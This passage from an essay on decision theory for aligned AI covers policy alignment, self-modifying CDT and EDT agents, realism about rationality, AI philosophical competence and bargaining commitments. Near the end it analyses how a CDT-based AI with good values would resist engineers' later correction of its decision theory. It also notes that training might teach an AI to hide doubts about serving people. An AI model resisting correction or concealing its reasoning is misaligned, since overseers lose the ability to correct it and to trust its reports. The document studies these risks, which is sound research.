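Demski adds that the second formula should use a causal version of "if" when the human reasons causally. Policy alignment therefore takes the decision theory from the human too.

The human in this formula judges what the AI would do if it had certain evidence, without assuming that the evidence is true. This can give a different answer from scoring acts as they happen. An overseer who uses EDT and sees that the second transparent box is full would give a higher score for taking both boxes. If she had been asked earlier which policy the AI should follow, she would have chosen one that leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy usually find the second box full. Demski compares policy alignment to updateless decision theory, with the human's point of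 view in place of the agent's earlier self.

Policy alignment would also remove the need to separate a person's beliefs from her utilities, which may be impossible to do from her behaviour even if she is perfectly rational. Someone who never prepares for floods may think floods are very unlikely, or she may care very little about what happens in one. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that an agent's probabilities and utilities can change together without changing any of its choices. To work out what she would want it to do, an AI needs only the combination of her beliefs and utilities.

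In Demski's clearest example, a predictor, conventionally called Omega, puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box. The AI can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega's method is simple enough that a short proof establishes what it will do. The AI has had this proof in its database of mathematics from the beginning, but the human hasn't seen it.

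The value learner already knows how much is in the box, and all of a known sum is worth more than half of it, so it takes everything. Omega predicts this, and the AI gets $10. An AI that follows policy alignment considers the choice from the human's point of view. She doesn't know what is in the box, but she expects an AI that takes half to receive $500 and an AI that takes everything to receive $10, so she would want it to take half. Demski deliberately gives the value learner an updateless decision theory, but it still gets $10 because it knew the proof from the start.

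But the $500 depends on how the human reasons. If she used CDT and Omega had already filled the box, she would think taking everything doubles the AI's winnings whatever the box holds. An AI that followed her judgement would get $10, like the value learner. Policy alignment gives an AI the human's decision theory whether or not she would keep it after reflection.

### Whether the value learner is just optimising badly

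A commenter on *Policy Alignment* thought Demski's examples showed only that the value learner was bad at maximising the correct utility function. The commenter argued that all of decision theory is about how to maximise a utility function properly. If the proof weren't among the AI's starting assumptions, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500. The commenter restated Demski's claim as "Even if you know the correct utility function, optimizing it is hard."

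Demski partly agreed, but replied that an AI can't maximise utility directly because it doesn't know exactly what its actions will lead to, so it has to maximise expected utility. That requires a set of starting beliefs, which can be a poor guide. Removing knowledge from those beliefs can help with Omega's box. But an AI that started with too little knowledge might not understand the consequences of its policies at all, or might strike strange bargains with the inhabitants of worlds it initially considered more probable than ours. Demski thinks the AI should start from the human's own beliefs.

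Demski and the commenter agree that the utility function alone isn't enough. They disagree about whether the missing parts belong to the AI's competence or to the human's preferences, and this affects what each would want the AI to do. The commenter gives the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no time to explain how. The commenter thinks it should buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski answers that she would approve of a general policy of buying tickets if she trusted the AI's confidence about lotteries, but wouldn't want it to act on that confidence if she had good reason not to trust it.

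Several people doubted that an AI should rely on human beliefs, since it might have much better ones. Demski replied that the AI could use any method of prediction that the person trusted more than her own judgement. It could also search through far more plans than she could and find actions she would never have thought of. But if it could win her approval only by explaining a plan, it would be changing the beliefs it was supposed to follow, and one commenter worried that it might manipulate her.

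Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the answer depended on what probabilities are, a question he had raised earlier. If they are objective, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they express how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn his. But he was so unsure what his probabilities should be that he doubted an AI should adopt them uncritically. Demski conceded that it is unclear whether anyone's current beliefs contain much that an AI should follow forever.

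Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an AI pursues human utilities according to its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what policy alignment would recommend. The two methods disagree about Omega's box, so the AI would ask before pressing the button. If Omega could also predict the human's answer, the AI would get $500 when told to take half and $10 when told to take everything.

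## Whether an AI with the right values would correct a wrong decision theory

Designers could worry less about an AI's first decision theory if the AI would eventually replace a bad one. An AI that wants to cure patients has a reason to replace a poor microscope, and how it makes decisions probably affects how many patients it cures at least as much as its equipment does. So it seems to have a reason to adopt whichever decision procedure would lead it to cure the most patients. But although it can compare microscopes by looking through them, to compare decision procedures it has to ask what would happen if it used each one, and decision theories disagree about how to answer such questions.

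### How an AI would redesign itself

Suppose an AI that uses CDT will face Newcomb's problem this evening, with the usual sums, and can rewrite its own program at noon. At one o'clock, a predictor with 90% accuracy will read the program and fill the boxes accordingly. Because the rewrite affects the prediction, CDT assigns the two programs the same values that EDT assigns the two acts, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The AI therefore installs the one-boxing program, and would pay up to $799,000 to do so.

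Now suppose the predictor read the program at eleven and has already filled the boxes. Nothing the AI does at noon can change what they contain, so CDT values a two-boxing program at $1,000 more than a one-boxing program. The AI keeps two-boxing, and would pay up to $1,000 to stop an engineer from changing it to one-box.

The AI's choice depends on whether its rewrite can influence the forecast. It can't if the predictor works from a copy of the program taken before the rewrite, even if the forecast is made afterward. An AI that expected to meet both kinds of predictor would write a successor that one-boxes when the forecast depends on the new program and two-boxes when it depends only on the old one. LessWrong users call this successor's theory "son of CDT".

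*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between copies, where each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The AI first has a chance to rewrite itself. Then someone copies it, each copy has another chance to rewrite itself, and the copies play. At the first chance, CDT favours becoming a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. If the AI misses that chance, neither copy will become a cooperator at the second, because each holds the other's choice fixed and so expects to get more by defecting.

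The AI wants the same things on both occasions. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that its preferences determine the best action only when combined with a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call this combination an "optimization target". An AI has a reason to get better at pursuing its current target but usually no reason to replace it. They describe CDT as "unstable under reflection", or "not self-recommending", terms they borrow from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham.

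EDT is also unstable. In another of their examples, an AI that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. Once the AI receives his message, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so EDT favours losing $100 million over losing $150 million. Before any message arrives, the expected losses are very different:

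- A policy of paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- A policy of refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An AI that follows evidential decision theory would therefore rewrite itself to refuse if it could do so before the message arrived. If it could rewrite itself only afterward, it would not, because becoming an AI that refuses would then be evidence of a terrible outcome.

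An AI that begins with CDT and one that begins with EDT can both improve on their first theory, but they don't arrive at the same place. The table assumes that each AI rewrites itself before it sees any boxes, and that the forecast is a good guide to what it will finally do:

| | Newcomb, forecast before the rewrite | Newcomb, forecast after it | Transparent boxes, forecast before the rewrite | Transparent boxes, forecast after it |
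|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | two-box | two-box | two-box | two-box |
| Began with CDT | two-box | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| EDT, never rewritten | one-box | one-box | two-box | two-box |
| Began with EDT | one-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |

Even the AI in the last row is updateless only about what it learns after the rewrite. If a predictor had told it before the rewrite that the coin in counterfactual mugging landed tails, it would write a successor that keeps the $100.

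### How much the first theory locks in

Old forecasts could matter a great deal if someone has kept an early copy of the AI. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who steals an AI's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows about the theft and can rewrite itself before he decides. If the AI would rewrite itself to refuse, he could work that out from the stolen program and would not release the virus.

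A CDT agent doesn't make the change. The researcher's forecast depends on the old program, so the agent treats the forecast as fixed and reasons that if the virus is coming anyway, paying him is $50 million cheaper than refusing. If it assigns probability x to his releasing the virus, it would pay up to x × $50 million to stop an engineer from reprogramming it to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein give an example where x is 1 and the agent might pay $49 million.

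A causal decision theorist does have a possible way out. If the researcher predicts by running the stolen program in detail, the AI may wonder whether it is the copy he is running. Suppose it gives this a probability of s and cares about the real AI's money. If it is the copy, rewriting itself prevents the blackmail and saves $100 million. If it is the real AI and the blackmail is certain, rewriting itself loses $50 million. It should rewrite itself when

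s × $100 million > (1 − s) × $50 million

which is to say when s is above one third. This doesn't help if the researcher can predict the AI by inspecting its code without running it.

Designers are better placed than the AI to prevent the problem. If they write a refusal into the original program, anyone who steals the program will find the refusal there, so the designers' decision causes the thief's forecast even by CDT's standard. CDT therefore gives designers a reason to install a different decision theory before the first version exists.

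An AI that starts with CDT would not necessarily keep it. By rewriting itself, it would fix most of its behaviour towards later predictors, but it would still deal badly with correlations it can't influence. For instance, it would defect against similar AIs in distant parts of the universe, since nothing it does now can affect them. Soares and Fallenstein's agents are also idealised. They know everything relevant, evaluate every possible action and change only when their current theory favours the change. An AI trained on human writing might change its mind because it found an argument convincing, as people do when they switch from taking two boxes to taking one.

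How much the weakness would matter depends on which other agents a CDT agent deals with. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. An AI that uses functional decision theory could adopt a policy of refusing anything less than $9.99 from a CDT agent, which would treat the policy as fixed, offer $9.99 and keep a cent. The other AI could apply the same policy to anything the CDT agent builds. The CDT agent can't prevent this by building a tougher successor if it believes that the other AI will ignore the successor's toughness.

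But the exploiter would have to know where the successor came from, and the successor would have good reason to hide it. It is also unclear what counts as a descendant. If the policy covered everything with a causal reasoner somewhere in its ancestry, it might cover every AI that humans ever build. An AI far ahead of its rivals might also prevent any such exploiter from appearing. The self-modification argument establishes that values do not select a unique final decision theory, but further assumptions are needed to show that the difference would be disastrous.

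### What would make a decision theory right

An AI can correct a wrong decision theory only if some theories are wrong. In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) roughly defines realism as the view that there are some things people should do or think, and anti-realism as the view that there are none. He argues that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. He compares an anti-realist who argues about whether CDT or EDT is correct to an atheist who enthusiastically follows debates about which god is the true one.

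Supporters of indirect normativity can avoid choosing between these views by defining the right theory as the one a person would endorse after ideal reflection. A complete description of her idealised values would then include her verdict on how to choose. But the AI would act on that verdict only if following it were one of its aims, as it is for an AI that maximises Christiano's U′. Suppose instead that the AI uses CDT and values only her money. If the predictor has already filled the boxes when the AI learns that she would endorse EDT, it still calculates that one-boxing would cost her $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

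If rationality has standards that don't depend on anyone's endorsement, even her most careful reflection could end in a mistake. Garfinkel describes a disagreement that seems to be about such a standard. The devil offers a man who cares only about pleasure and pain a lollipop and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of pleasure, in return for a year of certain, equally intense torture. The expected year of pleasure exactly offsets the year of torture, so the lollipop makes the offer worth accepting, according to an expected utility maximiser. A decision theorist who endorses risk aversion tells him to refuse, because he will almost certainly be tortured without getting the trillion years.

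Both advisers know what the man wants and what his chances are. If "he should accept" meant "accepting maximises the expected fulfilment of his desires", the first adviser would be saying something trivial and the second would be contradicting himself. Garfinkel takes this as a sign that they disagree about something beyond the man's psychology. If he is right, an AI could know all of a person's desires and still not know how she should act on them.

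If realism is true, there are facts about how to choose rationally, but an AI might have no way to discover them. Garfinkel finds it hard to answer the philosopher Sharon Street, who argued that there is no reason to expect natural selection to have made people's intuitions about what they should do track independent facts. The same doubt would apply to an AI that learned its intuitions about rationality from human writing and approval, even if it reasoned from them more carefully than people do.

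Several commenters on Garfinkel's post thought he had made anti-realism sound emptier than it is. One compared "should" to "simultaneous". Einstein showed that no relation between events has every property people associate with simultaneity, yet physicists still say that two things happened at the same time, and everyone understands the assumptions. Likewise, "you should update by Bayes' rule" might be shorthand for the claim that doing so gives accurate beliefs to people who want them. Garfinkel replied that people who say such things usually think it makes sense to disagree with them. Because people have finite lives, someone could accept every theorem about Bayesian updating in the long run and still recommend a more cautious rule.

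Dai pointed out in the same discussion that many people are realists about rationality but not about morality. Someone who holds both views could let an AI learn its values from people but would want it to find the correct decision theory, even if people would never accept that theory. That person would think it a mistake to make both the AI's values and its decision theory depend on what people endorse.

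### Which theory does better

An AI may not be able to skip this debate by using whichever procedure works best. Oesterheld has argued that there is no agreed way to score decision theories against each other, even on a single problem, and that finding one may be as hard as solving decision theory itself.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average, but each of them would have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Each comparison assumes one of the theories. Garfinkel makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Cooperators do better, by 2 to 1, if we imagine that both copies had been born with a different algorithm, but if we imagine changing only one copy's algorithm, the defector does better whatever its partner does.

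Schwarz argues that defenders of EDT who ask why two-boxers aren't rich have already assumed that EDT supplies the right comparison. If they appeal instead to the fact that one-boxers end up with more money, the same argument would favor CDT in other problems, where its followers end up with more. His example is a baseball bet from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells the gambler whether she will win her bet.

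If an evidential decision theorist hears that she will win her bet, she prefers the bet that wins $2, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers the one that loses $1. Both are bets on the Red Sox, so she backs them every time and loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal decision theorist knows that her bet doesn't affect the game, so she backs the Yankees and wins 70 cents a game on average. An AI that chose its decision theory by looking at which theorist made more money would pick evidential decision theory after watching Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory after watching the baseball bets.

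According to *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, there is no well-defined fact about which theory is better. Garfinkel is somewhat more hopeful about comparing algorithms than about comparing principles, if someone first specifies how to measure performance. For instance, advocates of CDT and EDT would agree that an AI that has to interact with predictors and can't rewrite itself shouldn't run CDT. But they would be agreeing about engineering, and the designers would still have to specify which alternatives to compare. Garfinkel thinks there is a less than 10% chance that research into the correct theory will help prevent large-scale AI accidents.

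A guaranteed loss might be a fairer test, since losing money whatever happens is bad by either theory's standards. *Dutch-Booking CDT* reports that a bookmaker can exploit CDT agents whose causal expectations differ from their conditional ones. Suppose a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem thinks, while she is deciding, that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. She is then glad to pay $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the box is full. Taking both boxes gives her evidence that the opaque box is probably empty, so the ticket is now worth only $10 to her, and she sells it back for $15. She has lost $30, whatever is in the box.

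She could avoid being exploited if she saw the second offer coming. She could also avoid it if she knew herself well enough to expect to two-box, because she would then have thought from the start that the box was probably empty. Such an argument may show that some causal reasoners need to revise how they bet, but it doesn't show that EDT is the correct replacement, since the evidential investor who pays $100 million to avoid bad news can be exploited too.

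### Whether an AI could reason its way to the answer

Experiments won't settle which decision theory is right, so an AI that wanted to correct its own would have to do philosophy. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, worries about AI in general because he thinks a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. At first he saw only three ways for this to go well. People could solve the problems in advance and program in the solutions, learn how philosophical reasoning works and program that in, or have the AI learn it from people.

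Dai came to the second option through decision theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) recounts that he took up decision theory at about 25 to understand where probabilities come from, and found it too hard to finish. About ten years later he asked where decision theory comes from, and concluded that it comes from philosophers trying to do philosophy, which nobody understands well. Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophers do philosophy and how to do it better.

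Two copies of an otherwise successful AI illustrate the difficulty. They share people's values, face no threats, and are considering acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Their instructions are to use the most reasonable decision theory, but they don't know which one that is. They agree to leave the question to further copies, then realise that they are the copies assigned to answer it. They could try to work out from their developers' opinions what the developers would have concluded under ideal conditions, but nobody told them which conditions are ideal.

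The copies in the story may be intelligent and well motivated. They may excel at everything that someone can check, such as proving theorems and forecasting elections, because their training rewarded correct answers. But nobody could reward them in the same way for a correct answer to Newcomb's problem. The best language models already answer almost all of DTBench's competence questions correctly, but those questions cover only what each theory implies.

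Dai discussed this gap in an interview published in June 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation, including whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. In another Forethought interview, the speakers asked whether people could even tell if an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, since they would have to judge work beyond their own level. The speakers also discussed the risk that people would train AI systems not to reach conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. One-boxing seems weird to many two-boxers, and two-boxing seems weird to many one-boxers, so an AI's verdict might depend on who trained it.

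Training an AI to be loyal could also interfere with its philosophical reasoning. An honest philosopher today should be unsure what values are and whether there are moral facts that everyone ought to follow. An AI with such doubts could not be certain that it ought to serve people, and its training might teach it to suppress or hide them. Designers might avoid this problem by using one system to do philosophical research, with no power to act, and another to follow instructions without taking a view on the nature of value.

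Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more optimistic. He acknowledges that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions and that success isn't guaranteed, but he sees reasons to think AI could do good philosophy and describes how it might happen. His case has some support from the fact that philosophy students get better at spotting bad arguments even though nobody can look up the answers. An AI could learn that skill from their teachers. It's less clear whether the skill would be enough for decision theory, because many of the best teachers have disagreed for over fifty years about which argument in that debate is the bad one.

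A commenter on Dai's 2023 post thought philosophy goes wrong when it loses contact with reality, and expected to learn more by founding a company than by thinking in isolation. He also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai replied that this was definitely possible and that he wished more people were studying it. Another commenter concluded instead that if philosophical method depends partly on what people endorse, a more intelligent AI won't automatically arrive at the methods they endorse, so people have more reason to work out what those are before handing philosophy over to it.

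### Putting the question off

People may not need to settle this question soon. Designers could keep the AI correctable, give people and AI systems as long as they need to think, and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. An AI built on this plan would avoid actions that make sense only under a decision theory people might reject, and would help people examine the theories. One of Dai's acquaintances expects the first general AI to have a large lead and, if it is aligned, to make uploading, or running people as software, possible soon afterwards. The AI could then leave the philosophy to the uploaded people.

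Waiting would often do little harm. CDT and EDT agree about nearly everything an AI would do in its first years, such as designing drugs or running power stations. If trade with distant civilisations is worthwhile, it will probably still be worthwhile after a century of thought. Waiting would also give people time to catch the AI's mistakes.

People disagree about when to take that time. One participant in an EA Forum discussion suggested that a pause in AI development might be about ten times as useful once AI can help with the problems. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. He argued that pausing now could make a later pause more likely by setting a precedent, and more useful by making the next AI systems better aligned and more productive at the work people care about. If the first pause lasted until people could build AI that is philosophically competent as well as aligned, later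 pauses would be much easier.

Having the right values doesn't guarantee that an AI will accept correction, though. An AI that uses CDT has a reason to rewrite itself as early as possible, because the rewrite can't influence forecasts made before it. It also has a reason to resist some later corrections. If engineers decided after ten years that EDT was right and tried to install it, the AI would calculate that one-boxing on old forecasts would cost people $1,000 each time. Because it shares their values, it would resist on their behalf. Designers who want to postpone the question therefore have to prevent the AI from freely rewriting itself, or give it a separate reason to accept correction.

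### Commitments that cannot wait

Putting the question off is hardest when other agents are making commitments of their own. Suppose two AIs have to split $10. If neither has made a commitment, they split it evenly. An AI that commits itself first to accepting no less than $9.99 gets it, because the other would rather have a cent than nothing. If both commit themselves, neither gets anything. Let c be an AI's credence that the other has already made this commitment:

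- Committing: (1 − c) × $9.99
- Waiting: (1 − c) × $5 + c × $0.01

Under CDT, committing is better unless c is above 99.8%. If a failed deal also led to a conflict that cost the AI $100, committing would be better only if c were below about 4.8%. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how bad a conflict would be.

It also depends on the decision theory. Suppose the other AI is 90% likely to do whatever this one does, and ignore the cost of conflict. Under EDT, committing is worth 0.1 × $9.99, or about $1, because the other AI will probably commit too. Waiting is worth about $4.50. Two evidential AIs would wait and split the money, while two causal ones would rush to commit and get nothing. An AI told to "avoid hasty commitments unless waiting would be too costly" would have to work out the cost of waiting with the decision theory that its designers had hoped not to rely on.

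More thought can do harm in these situations. If one AI studies another long enough to predict it exactly, the second has an incentive to commit to a hard bargain, knowing that the first will foresee this and give in. An AI that never studied its opponent would be harder to pressure this way. An AI that postponed all commitments also could not credibly refuse blackmail, so the researcher with the virus could count on it to pay.

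Designers could give the AI a few simple commitments before they have a complete theory, such as never paying blackmailers. But they would have to define blackmail, which is difficult. A supplier who threatens to stop deliveries unless he gets a higher price is bargaining, but an AI with too broad a definition might refuse to pay him and leave a hospital without oxygen. If the definition were too narrow, a blackmailer could get around it by rephrasing his demand.

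To leave room for later discoveries, the AI could promise to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have chosen at the start, rather than commit to a fixed policy. It could then refuse a blackmailer today and still revise its reasons, as long as other agents believed the promise. But it would have to define "wiser" before becoming wiser. It might define it as "better at Bayesian reasoning about the possibilities I can already imagine". If it later concluded that Bayesian reasoning was a mistake, or thought of a possibility it had missed, it would still be bound by the old definition.
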